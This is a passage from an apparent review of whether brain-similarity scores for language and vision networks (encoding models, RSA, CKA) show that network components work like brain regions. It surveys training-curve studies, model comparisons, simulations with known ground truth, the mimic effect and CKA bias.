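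The scores stayed near the level of random weights for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply to a peak somewhere between 2 and 8 billion, and then levelled off or declined. The curves looked similar at every network size. When the researchers took the same number of units (128) from each network, larger networks didn't reliably score higher, so some of the advantage of large networks in other studies may come from giving the regression more features.

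AlKhamissi and colleagues compared these curves with two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowledge of linguistic rules, such as subject-verb agreement, and they measured it with two collections of grammar tests. Functional competence is the use of language to reason about the world, and they measured it with six tests of general knowledge and common sense. Formal competence rose early and levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. Formal competence predicted the brain score significantly better than functional competence did, and they conclude that formal competence "actively drives" the similarity early in training.

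The timing is weak evidence that formal competence raises the brain score. Anything a network learns early and then stops improving at, such as word frequencies or which words tend to occur together, would produce a similar curve. The brain score also began to rise before formal competence did, which is hard to explain if competence is the cause. This may be because the grammar tests mark answers only as right or wrong and so miss gradual progress, as AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest.

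The same data weaken the case that next-word prediction explains brain scores. Better prediction correlated with higher brain scores for roughly the first 2 billion tokens of training. After that, prediction kept improving but the correlation faded.

### Learned statistics and shared roles

Some components acquire their role in training, such as the BERT head that links verbs to their objects. If such a component's score was at least as high before training, the score is no evidence for that role. Comparisons with random weights can therefore count against a functional analogy. They provide much weaker support for one, because training also teaches a network the statistics of its material, such as which words occur in similar contexts, and brain activity during reading or listening may reflect the same statistics.

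GloVe, the set of static word vectors in the confound analyses, illustrates the problem. Its vectors come from counts of which words occur near each other in a large collection of text, so its contribution to a score depends entirely on language. But GloVe is only a list of vectors and doesn't process sentences, so no part of it could play the role of the angular gyrus. Likewise, one would expect the reversal between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 whether the networks share roles with the brain or only the statistics of the listeners' language. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction and write that encoding models don't test whether the brain uses the same algorithms.

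Parra tried to find out which properties of English matter by training networks on altered stories and scoring them on the 243 sentences.

| Training text | Score (average of three layers) |
|---|---|
| Original stories | 0.107 |
| Each content word replaced by an invented word | 0.115 |
| Word order shuffled within sentences | about 0.103 |
| Content words exchanged within the same part of speech | about 0.100 |
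| Shuffled and exchanged | 0.096 |

Neither shuffling the words in the training text nor replacing words with invented ones lowered the score significantly. The networks trained on invented words had little chance to learn the content words in the test sentences, so their scores can hardly reflect what those words mean. A network can learn almost nothing about word order from shuffled sentences, which makes it less likely that knowledge of grammar drives the score, at least on this dataset. With only three networks per condition, though, Parra could have missed small effects.

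Parra also moved trained layers from one network to another. When all 12 layers of an English-trained network received their input from the token vectors of a Python, C or machine-code network, the score at the tenth layer was about 0.07, compared with 0.114 when they received the English network's own token and position vectors. The code networks' vectors may have lacked the necessary information or held it in a format the English layers couldn't use. The attention heads were identical in both cases, so a head's brain score depends on the network around it as well as on its own weights.

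## Whether the scores can tell different networks apart

If several networks with very different designs predict a brain region equally well, researchers can't tell from the scores which design, if any, works like the region. Most of the evidence on this comes from vision, where there are many kinds of network to compare.

### Equal scores from different designs

Storrs and colleagues used RSA to compare nine image classifiers, with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters, with fMRI recordings of 24 people looking at 62 images. With the networks' raw activations, scores for inferior temporal cortex varied considerably, and no layer of any network reached the noise ceiling.

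They then reweighted the features. For each layer, they found the 100 dimensions along which its responses to about 3,000 other photographs varied most, and computed a separate RDM for each dimension. They combined these RDMs using weights fitted to the brain data, and tested the result on people and images left out of the fitting. A second round of fitting combined the layers. Reweighting within layers improved the match by 124%, and after fitting, all nine trained networks had equivalently high scores. Deeper networks did no better than shallow ones.

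Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned suitable features but in different proportions from the brain. The networks' shared traits, such as stacked layers of filters that each cover a small part of the image, seemed to matter more than their differences. This supports a broad family of models but gives no reason to prefer one member. However, the study used only 62 images, so it could have missed small differences between networks.

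All nine networks process images in a hierarchy, with each layer building on earlier ones. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested whether accurate prediction requires such a hierarchy. They trained networks directly on the fMRI recordings that Doerig and colleagues also used, to predict activity in the visual areas V1 to V4. One network had a single stack of layers for all four areas, while the other had a branch for each area, with no connections between branches.

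The two networks predicted V1 to V3 about equally well, and the branched one did somewhat better in V4. However, only the single stack learned a hierarchy. Its lower layers mattered most for V1 and progressively less towards V4, whereas the branched network's lower layers mattered at least as much for V4 as for V1. Deleting the V1 branch would not change the predictions for the other areas, but inactivating V1 in the brain greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. The branched network therefore has the wrong causal organisation, which its prediction accuracy does not reveal.

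This weakens one part of Cao and Yamins's case for vision networks, the match between the order of the layers and the order of the brain areas. They could reply that the branched network fails their other condition, because it outputs predicted brain activity and doesn't recognise anything. Both networks also left much of the activity unexplained, so a more accurate model might still need a hierarchy. The best models explained 37% to 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and area.

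### 47 models and ten viewers

Höfling and colleagues compared a much wider range of networks, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. Of their 47 models, 26 had the same basic architecture and training images but had learned different tasks, such as estimating depth. The others included networks that name objects or recognise actions, as well as CLIP, which matches images with captions; VGGT, which reconstructs scenes in three dimensions; and V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. The researchers scored every model on 19 visual regions, using both RSA and encoding models.

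V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores on both metrics, but versions of CLIP and VGGT were also among the best. In V4, for example, two versions of V-JEPA 2 and one of CLIP each explained 24% of the variance in the encoding analysis.

Höfling and colleagues decided which models were effectively tied by repeatedly drawing ten viewers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculating the best model's average score. This gave a 95% interval, and they treated any model whose average fell inside it as equivalent to the best. Most regions had several equivalent models.

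This rule can count two models as equivalent even when one beats the other by a small margin in all ten viewers, because the interval reflects how much the viewers differ from each other. Comparing the two models within each viewer would separate them. The ties therefore mean that the differences between models are small compared with the differences between viewers, and a more sensitive analysis might still rank the models reliably.

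Höfling and colleagues also compared the models with two references based on how well people's brain recordings predict each other. The lower reference is how well one person's recording of a region predicts another person's, and the upper reference is how well the average of the other nine people's recordings predicts it. The best models reached or passed the lower reference in almost all regions in the encoding analysis, but not in the RSA analysis.

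Measured against the lower reference, one person's recording, encoding scores leave almost no room for a better model to stand out. But a single recording is noisy, so it is a rather weak standard. The average of nine recordings is less noisy and sets a substantially higher standard, and Höfling and colleagues suggest it may be a more meaningful target.

### Matching a region's relations to other regions

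Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test. One person's V1 resembles another person's V1 closely, V2 a little less and a region that responds to faces much less. If a layer really resembles V1, it should show the same pattern. For a region *r* in person *p*, the pattern is a list of similarity scores *M* with each of the *N* regions in another person *t*:

α*ᵣ* = [*M*(*pᵣ*, *t*₁), *M*(*pᵣ*, *t*₂), …, *M*(*pᵣ*, *t*ₙ)]

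The researchers made the same list for a network layer, using its activations in place of *pᵣ*, and correlated the two lists. In this invented example, 1.0 is how well one person's V1 matches another's.

| Region in person *t* | Another person's V1 | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| V4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Face region | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the V1 pattern | | 1 | 0 |

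An ordinary benchmark would rank the two layers equally for V1, since both score 0.5. But layer A's scores fall off across the regions just as V1's do, while layer B matches every region about equally well. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so a layer that matches every region poorly could still have the right pattern. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a model to be equivalent to the best one on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

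The patterns in the brain were very consistent across people and differed between regions. For six of the 19 regions, they also resembled the anatomical connections between regions, estimated from scans of 1,065 people, more than expected by chance. No model reproduced a region's pattern as well as other people's brains did. The models with the highest ordinary scores often did not have the best patterns. Requiring both a high score and a good pattern left far fewer candidates for most regions. V-JEPA 2 had poor patterns in most regions and was eliminated from most of them. These results come from RSA.

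Some of the gap between models and brains may come from the scanner. An fMRI recording blurs neighbouring regions together, which affects both sides of a comparison between two people but only one side of a comparison between a network and a person. Even a perfect copy of V1's neurons might therefore match a brain less well than another person's recording does. However, the blur can't easily explain why some models did much better than others.

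Höfling and colleagues use their results to distinguish predictive tools from computational models. A predictive tool only has to forecast brain activity accurately, but a computational model also has to process the stimulus in something like the way the region does. A linear regression should not be able to turn one visual area's responses into another's, so a good computational model of V1 should not predict the higher areas well. In the encoding analysis, V-JEPA 2 predicted V1 and higher areas comparably well, which may make it an excellent tool for forecasting responses in all of them but makes it a poor candidate for a model of any one.

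Researchers could apply the same test to BERT's attention heads. In Kumar and colleagues' recordings, several people listened to the same story, so researchers could measure how well one listener's angular gyrus predicts each region of another listener's brain and compare that pattern with how well a head's output predicts the same regions.

### Using differences between brains as the standard

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a network should count as brain-like only if it differs from individual brains no more than those brains differ from each other. A model of a whole organism would also have to meet this standard in its behaviour.

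To test the internal responses, researchers choose a metric and calculate the distance between every pair of individuals and between the network and each individual. They then test statistically whether the two sets of distances differ. The network passes if the test finds no difference and its distances to individuals aren't systematically larger than the distances between individuals.

Comparing a network's predictions with those made from another animal's brain rules out networks whose scores look respectable only without that comparison. In one part of monkeys' frontal cortex, for example, the best networks predict activity far less well than another monkey's recordings do. The comparison can also show that networks have little room left to improve on a benchmark. On a classic set of recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, networks predict activity about 90% as well as another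 monkey's recordings do.

But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. With few animals or noisy recordings, the statistical test has little power, so a poor model can pass. Feather and colleagues accept that many models may pass when data are limited, and that a pass may only mean the data can't falsify the best models. They propose continuing to test models with new stimuli, recordings and metrics. They also suggest that a network could be more similar to individual brains than those brains are to each other, because it resembles an average brain more than any single brain does.

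The result also depends on the metric. Höfling and colleagues' best networks met the standard in almost all regions when scored with encoding models but not when scored with RSA, although the networks and recordings were the same.

### Mappings that relate one animal to another

Cao and Yamins required the mapping from a network to an animal to be of the same type as the mapping between two animals. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), they and Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and other colleagues tried to identify that type by looking for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one individual's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Matching individual neurons with each other is very strict, linear regression is more flexible, and a neural network with several layers can fit almost anything.

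The study first used simulated animals, which were copies of one vision network trained from different random starting weights. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into an output using a fixed curve called the activation function. The weighted sums in different copies were almost linearly related, but the outputs were much less so. The best mapping between copies therefore reversed the activation function, applied a linear regression and then applied the activation function again.

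This mapping predicted responses more accurately than ordinary regression and distinguished the layers better. Matching individual units was so strict that it often failed to match the same layer in two copies, while the multilayer network was so flexible that it made different layers harder to tell apart. Thobani and colleagues conclude that there doesn't have to be a trade-off between predicting accurately and distinguishing mechanisms.

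The results for real brains are less clear. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the new mapping again predicted responses better than linear regression did. In human fMRI it had no advantage, perhaps because each voxel combines so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears. Thobani and colleagues compared only a few mapping types, so a better one may exist.

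They also recommend mapping in both directions. An encoding model can ignore features of the network that the brain lacks, but those features lower the score when researchers predict the network from the brain. Thobani and colleagues tried this with networks whose neighbouring units respond to similar things, as neighbouring neurons in visual cortex do. These networks predicted human visual cortex about as well as networks without this arrangement, but brain recordings predicted the activations of some of them much better.

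The reverse direction therefore penalises networks with many features that the brain lacks. But it also penalises a network for features that the brain does have if the recording misses the relevant neurons. Thobani and colleagues name neuron sampling as a possible limitation, and fMRI's low resolution could cause a similar problem.

### Comparing decoded decisions

Two systems can share much of the same visual information and still sort images differently. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, therefore compare only the information useful for a particular decision.

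One method compares how two systems classify the same images, for example as boats or planes. It reduces each system's responses to 25 dimensions and finds the direction that best separates boats from planes. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, and images near the middle are hard to classify. The method then correlates the two systems' decision variables across images of the same category and corrects for noise. A high correlation means that the boats closest to the planes in one system are also closest to them in the other.

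One study used recordings from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that saw 3,200 images in eight categories. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, but the average correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was only 0.29. More accurate networks tended to resemble the monkeys less (r = −0.70), the opposite of the trend Yamins and colleagues found among earlier networks. Networks trained on larger collections of images, or trained to resist small misleading changes to pixels, did no better.

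These recordings come from the same dataset on which Feather and colleagues found, using linear prediction, that networks predict a monkey's neural responses almost as well as another monkey's responses do. When decision variables are compared instead, networks are only about half as similar to a monkey as another monkey is.

This method comes closer than the others to measuring how a system uses information, but it assumes how the information is read out. The monkeys only looked at the images and made no decisions about them. Qian and colleagues chose the direction that works best for a linear classifier, and the monkeys' brains may read out the information differently. The figure of 0.57 also comes from a single pair of animals, so it gives little idea of how much monkeys vary.

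### Combining several metrics

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested metrics on groups that they already knew to be different. They divided 35 vision networks into families by architecture and type of training, then measured how well each metric separated the families:

*d*′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √[½(σ²_within + σ²_between)]

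Here μ is the average similarity between pairs of networks, either within a family or between families, and σ² is the variance of those similarities. RSA had a *d*′ of 3.95, and linear prediction had a *d*′ of 2.09. Wu and colleagues then combined seven metrics by repeatedly adjusting each one's table of similarities towards the others, which strengthens relationships that appear in several metrics. The combined measure had a *d*′ of 12.42. For human brain regions, a similar combination had a *d*′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single metric.

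Part of this improvement may come from the procedure itself, which pulls similar items closer together and so reduces the variance within groups. A simple average of the metrics didn't produce the same gain. More importantly, Wu and colleagues compared networks only with networks, and brain regions only with brain regions. They showed that the combined metrics can be used to distinguish families of networks or brain regions, but not to identify which network works like a given brain region.

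Wu and colleagues also disagree with Thobani and colleagues about which metrics best distinguish brain regions. Wu's team found that matching individual units did this better than linear prediction, while Thobani's team found the reverse, even though both used responses to 1,000 photographs from the same fMRI collection. One reason may be that Wu's team used ordinary regression, which overfits more than the ridge regression Thobani's team used.

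The two teams also measured discrimination differently. Thobani and colleagues used the silhouette score, (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average dissimilarity within a group and *b* is the average dissimilarity to other groups. As a hypothetical example, a strict metric might give average similarities of 0.2 within a region and 0.1 between regions, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. A flexible metric might give 0.7 and 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1.

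| Invented metric | *d*′ | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.3 | 0.11 |
| Flexible | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The strict metric does best on *d*′ because its scores vary so little, while the flexible metric does best on the silhouette score because it rates two recordings of the same region as similar. Which metric is most discriminating therefore depends on how discrimination is defined.

### Can better metrics restore the inference?

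Defenders of brain scores can argue that the ties show only that the usual tests are too easy. Feather and colleagues point out that science never proves a model correct and can only eliminate its rivals. Stricter metrics do eliminate some. The pattern test, for example, ruled out models that ordinary scores could not. As in the Bayesian example, passing a test is stronger evidence when a network that shares only input information with the brain would probably fail. Researchers can check how well a test eliminates wrong models by using simulations in which they know the true model.

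Some defenders also appeal to what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Networks that master hard enough tasks should therefore converge on solutions like the brain's. Qian and colleagues found that similarity declined among more accurate networks, which counts against this, at least for sorting photographs. A defender could reply that sorting photographs isn't hard enough to force networks and brains to the same solution.

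Better metrics can make a score more informative about the first condition for a functional analogy, that both parts respond to the same things. But even a perfect score would apply only to the stimuli in the experiment. A network that matches the brain on three-second clips of everyday scenes may differ from it on other images.

The condition that both systems use the result in the same way is a more serious problem for these scores. Suppose one of BERT's attention heads passes every test for similarity to the angular gyrus. An engineer adds an exact copy of this head but sets all the weights that carry the copy's output to the rest of the network to zero. The copy produces the same output as the original for every sentence, so it gets the same encoding score, RSA score, pattern across regions, reverse mapping and decoded decisions. Yet the copy has no role in BERT, and a behavioural test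 wouldn't reveal this either, because BERT's behaviour hasn't changed.

Real components are rarely this isolated, but later layers may use only a small part of a head's output. No metric that compares only responses can detect this, however strict, because the original head and its copy differ only in what happens to their output.

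## Simulations and proofs where the computation is known

Nobody knows exactly what the angular gyrus computes, so nobody can check whether a high score there has led to the right conclusion. Researchers can check this when they compare two artificial networks, because they know how both work. These tests are also easier than tests on brains, because researchers have complete access to the activations and there is often no noise. A measure that leads to wrong conclusions under these conditions is unlikely to do better with brain scans.

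### Two networks with the same output

A linear network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It receives three stimuli, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and passes each one through unchanged. A second network multiplies the first number by 10 on the way into the hidden layer and divides it by 10 on the way out. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but the distances between the three stimuli's hidden states are different in each network.

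| Pair of stimuli | Hidden distance, first network | Hidden distance, second network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 2) | 2.24 | 10.2 |

RSA compares the two columns of distances, which have a rank correlation of 0.5 and an ordinary correlation of −0.32. A researcher who saw only the RSA score would therefore think the networks were rather different. But linear regression maps one hidden layer perfectly onto the other, because it can undo the multiplication by 10.

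Networks that compute different functions can just as easily get perfect scores. Suppose a third and a fourth network both have the first network's hidden layer, but the third outputs the sum of the two hidden units and the fourth outputs the first unit minus the second. For the stimulus (0, 2), the third outputs 2 and the fourth outputs −2. Their RSA score is 1 and regression is again perfect, because their hidden layers are the same.

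### When geometry follows function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that such cases are the rule in two-layer linear networks unless something restricts the weights. A network of this kind computes

**ŷ** = **W**₂**W**₁**x**

where **W**₁ maps the input to the hidden layer and **W**₂ maps the hidden layer to the output. For any invertible matrix **Q**, one can replace **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹, and the product stays the same. In the example, **Q** multiplies the first hidden unit by 10. Braun and colleagues worked out the complete set of weights that reach the lowest possible error on the training data. Within that set, the hidden layer can take almost any form. In one of their illustrations, a network that correctly places items in a hierarchy has hidden states that trace the outline of an elephant.

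They also identified two kinds of solution in which the training data alone determine the distances between hidden states. One kind minimizes the size of the weights, ‖**W**₁‖² + ‖**W**₂‖². The other minimizes the combined size of the hidden activity and readout weights, ‖**W**₁**X**‖² + ‖**W**₂‖², where **X** contains all the training inputs. If two networks have learned the same task with the same kind of solution, their hidden layers differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves every distance unchanged, so RSA correctly gives them a perfect score. If the networks have different kinds of solution, the score is imperfect even though they compute the same function, unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, in which case the two kinds coincide.

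Even under these conditions, networks with the same geometry can compute different functions. For example, one network may pass its two inputs through unchanged while another swaps them, but their smallest-weight solutions have the same distances between hidden representations. The conditions guarantee that the same function produces the same geometry, but a researcher who wants to infer function from a high RSA score needs the converse.

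Braun and colleagues showed that a network needs a geometry that reflects the task if it is to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to perform well on new data or to be robust to noise in its input. With noise scaled to the size of the data, the expected error grows with ‖**W**₁**X**‖² + ‖**W**₂‖². The lowest possible value of this sum is 6, and it is 7 for the first network in the example and about 105 for the second. Synapses are noisy, so the brain may well be under pressure to avoid solutions like the second. Training artificial networks from small initial weights also tends to produce geometries that reflect the task, which may be why Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks had such similar geometries. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency, though, and say that nobody can assume without justification that function and geometry go together.

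Their simulations of linear prediction are more directly relevant to encoding models. How well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on the kinds of solution the two networks used, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. When the functions differed, the best predictors were hidden layers that also carried input information their own network's task didn't need. Such layers can predict many others because they discard little of the input.

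The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found the same freedom in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images so that the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing how the network classified any training image. They could also change the geometry by adding hidden units with no outgoing connections, equivalent to the disconnected copy of an attention head.

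### Two meanings of "functional"

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, concluded that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Under the paper's definitions, sufficiency is consistent with the networks that share a hidden layer and give different outputs, despite the apparent contradiction.

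For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is the output it produces for each input. Almudévar and Ortega instead define functional similarity between two layers, Z₁ and Z₂, with respect to some task Y:

I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0

The quantity I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) is the information about Y that Z₁ adds when Z₂ is already known. The two layers are functionally similar if neither adds information about Y beyond what the other contains. Their existing readouts may give quite different outputs, as long as ideal readouts would do equally well with either layer.

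Representational similarity is the same condition with the input itself in place of Y. If two layers contain the same information about a photograph, they must also contain the same information about whether it shows a dog, so representational similarity is sufficient for the condition on Y. It isn't necessary, because two layers could contain the same information about whether there is a dog but discard different background details.

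A real readout can't extract all the information, so Almudévar and Ortega also define a version that includes only what a limited set of readouts, such as linear ones, can extract. In the worked example, the two senses of "functional" lead to different conclusions.

| Pair of networks | RSA (rank correlation) | Same output from their own readouts? | Same information for a new linear readout? |
|---|---|---|---|
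| One hidden unit multiplied by 10, with a readout that compensates | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Same hidden layer, different readouts | 1 | No | Yes |

The first pair also shows that similarity depends on which mappings a researcher allows. The two hidden layers are equivalent if any linear mapping is allowed, but not if only rotations and uniform scaling are, because one unit has grown and the other hasn't. RSA behaves much like the stricter test. Across pairs of layers in fully connected networks, the two measures were closely related (*R*² = 0.91).

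Almudévar and Ortega checked the theory on 58 image networks, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small fitted mapping. They then compared the hybrid's accuracy with the original network's. As representational similarity approached 1, the hybrid almost always reached at least 95% of the original accuracy, but it often did so at low similarity too. In many pairs, stitching worked much better in one direction than in the other because one layer had lost information that the other kept. The researchers didn't test transformers or stitch convolutional networks to fully connected ones.

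The guarantee is of little use for brain scores. It requires that each system can be reconstructed from the other almost without loss, but an encoding model normally predicts in only one direction and leaves much of the recording unexplained. Even where the guarantee applies, it establishes little more than the first condition for a functional analogy, that both parts respond to the same things.

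### Putting a known network in the brain's place

These proofs establish what can happen, but not how often real comparisons go wrong. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, estimated this by replacing the brain recordings with the activations of an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They then scored candidate networks against it and checked whether the one with the right architecture scored highest.

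Three of the six architectures were convolutional (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). A fourth, CORnet-S, is recurrent, meaning it feeds activity back into itself. The other two were a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining features and combining patches of the image. The correct candidate usually had the same architecture and training images as the target but different random starting weights. The researchers used 3,200 images of objects from a Brain-Score benchmark. They sampled noise-free activations from 3,000 units in each target layer, far more than the number of neurons that electrodes usually reach.

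With linear regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest, so a researcher who trusted the ranking would have concluded that the target had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), the right architecture always scored highest, though sometimes by a small margin.

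That test included the exact architecture among the candidates, which never happens with a brain. Han and colleagues therefore ran a second test without it, checking only whether networks of the right general type scored higher. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, using two convolutional targets and one transformer target. With CKA, the two types didn't differ significantly for seven layers of the convolutional network ResNet34 and seven layers of the transformer. With regression, they didn't differ significantly for six layers of ResNet34 but only one of the transformer. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped for almost every layer, so which type appeared to score higher could depend on which networks a researcher included.

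This matters for attention heads, because transformers have them and convolutional networks don't. If we often can't tell from the scores whether a target has attention heads, a high score for one head is poor evidence that a brain region works like an attention head.

Realistic images were better for identifying the right network than the pictures of texture and noise that Brain-Score used for the early visual areas V1 and V2. Part of the difference may come from the number of images, since the texture set had only 135 and the other sets had at least 3,000.

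Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicts recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet's activations. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of data differ, but it suggests that finding the right architecture might not raise the regression score.

### Recovering the right model from human judgements

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, built realistic noise into the same kind of test. They used behaviour because it is easier to simulate than brain recordings. They started with 4.5 million human judgements, each made by a person who saw three of 1,854 photographs and picked the odd one out.

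To predict these judgements, the researchers took a vision network's responses to the photographs and fitted a linear transformation to them, much as an encoding model does. They then computed a similarity S for every pair of photographs. The probability that photograph *a* is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

P(*a*) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

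T sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted it so that simulated people disagreed as much as real people, whose majority view predicts another person's answer 67.8% of the time.

They did this for 20 networks, then used each network in turn to generate artificial judgements. Each time, they refitted all 20 to those judgements and tested them on new photographs. If predictive accuracy identifies the right model, the network that generated the judgements should predict most accurately.

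With a few thousand training trials, the correct model fit best in less than 20% of the simulated experiments. With 100,000, a typical number for a small study, it fit best less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, still less than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so accuracy is informative, but it often favors the wrong model. Adding ten more candidates lowered the success rate with 4.2 million trials to about 70%.

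One version of CLIP often predicted the data best even when another network had generated them. Giving every network the same number of fitted weights didn't reduce the errors, so differences in that number didn't explain them. The network that generated the data was harder to identify when the fitted transformation had greatly changed its geometry. If a network must be changed a lot to fit human judgements, other networks changed in the same direction can predict the data it generates just as well.

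When Avitan and Golan allowed less fitting, the right model became easier to identify, but all the models predicted human judgements less accurately. Brain scores probably involve a similar trade-off, because encoding models also fit many weights. We don't know how severe it is for brain scores, because a voxel's response contains more information than a choice among three pictures and has different noise.

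### The mimic effect

The networks that wrongly scored highest in these simulations were ordinary vision networks that processed the whole image. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, found high RSA scores even for networks that ignored the objects in the pictures. They call this the mimic effect, which arises when two systems respond to different features of the stimuli, but stimuli that are alike in one feature also tend to be alike in the other. If glossy objects in an experiment are mostly round and matt ones mostly angular, a system that registers only gloss will have much the same representational geometry as one that registers only shape.

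The researchers trained one network normally to sort small photographs into ten categories. They trained a second network on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, at a location that depended on the category. They placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network's representations also had pixels far apart in the image. The second network learned to use only the altered pixel, and its accuracy was close to chance on images without it. On test images with the altered pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel locations didn't follow this pattern, and also when the test images had no altered pixels.

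Dujmović and colleagues repeated this with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, using small patches in place of pixels. Networks that relied entirely on the patches matched the monkeys' RDM as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The result is striking but contrived, because the researchers used the monkeys' RDM to decide where to put the patches, and the monkeys had seen the images without the patches.

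Their last experiment is harder to dismiss because they placed the pixels without using any brain data, relying only on how the categories were nested. Pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things. Within the animate group, pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network that used only these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. With randomly placed pixels, the match was significantly worse.

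Many real features could follow the same hierarchy, since dogs and cats resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape. Dujmović and colleagues therefore call the mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable". That claim goes further than their evidence. As they acknowledge, the experiments don't show that any such feature produced the scores in published studies, and showing this would require identifying the feature.

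The mimic effect is nevertheless a more serious problem than different uses of the same information. A network that checks the position of one pixel doesn't respond to the same things as the visual cortex, so it fails even the first condition for a functional analogy, despite its high RSA score. Encoding models can have the same problem. For example, language models trained only on text predict activity in the auditory cortex.

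### Equivalent codes with different geometries

Symmetrical stimuli can make equivalent systems look different, the opposite of the false resemblance that confounded stimuli can create. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates this with four neurons that respond to directions around a circle. Each neuron responds most to its preferred direction, less to nearby ones and not at all to those 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ without changing how well a suitable readout can recover the direction.

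The geometry changes with φ, the angle between the neurons' preferences and the stimuli. The similarity between the responses to two stimuli 90° apart, measured as a dot product, is sin φ × cos φ. When the preferences line up with the stimuli (φ = 0), each stimulus activates one neuron and the similarity is 0. At φ = 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons, neighbouring stimuli share one of them, and the similarity rises to 0.5.

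The same thing happened in networks that learned their own codes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten character, and φ differed from network to network. Among those with 15 active units, φ was strongly correlated with the similarity of the responses to two rotations (r = 0.76) but not with how accurately the network reproduced the images (r = 0.03). The more two networks differed in φ, the lower their CKA score (r = −0.91).

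The effect shrinks quickly as broadly tuned neurons are added. For *n* neurons that each cover half the circle, the largest change in normalised similarity is (2/*n*) tan(π/*n*), which is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.016 for 20. The effect stays large in bigger populations if tuning is narrow, and training sometimes left a network with only four effective neurons. The equivalence also holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If a task treats some directions differently, such as up and down, one φ may suit it better than another.

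### Scores that rise with the number of features

CKA, the better of the two measures in the first test by Han and colleagues, has a flaw of its own. In its standard form, it can come close to its maximum of 1 for two sets of random numbers that have nothing to do with each other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two random datasets with *N* stimuli and *P*₁ and *P*₂ features. When both have the same number of features, *P*, the formula simplifies to

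CKA ≈ *P* / (*P* + *N* + 1)

With 100 stimuli, random data score about 0.5 when each side has 100 features and 0.98 when each side has 5,000. The second case is not unusual when comparing a brain region with a network layer.

This happens because CKA's tables include each stimulus's similarity to itself. With many random features, different stimuli have almost no similarity to each other, but each is still perfectly similar to itself. Both tables then have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so they match. RSA normally avoids this by leaving out the diagonal.

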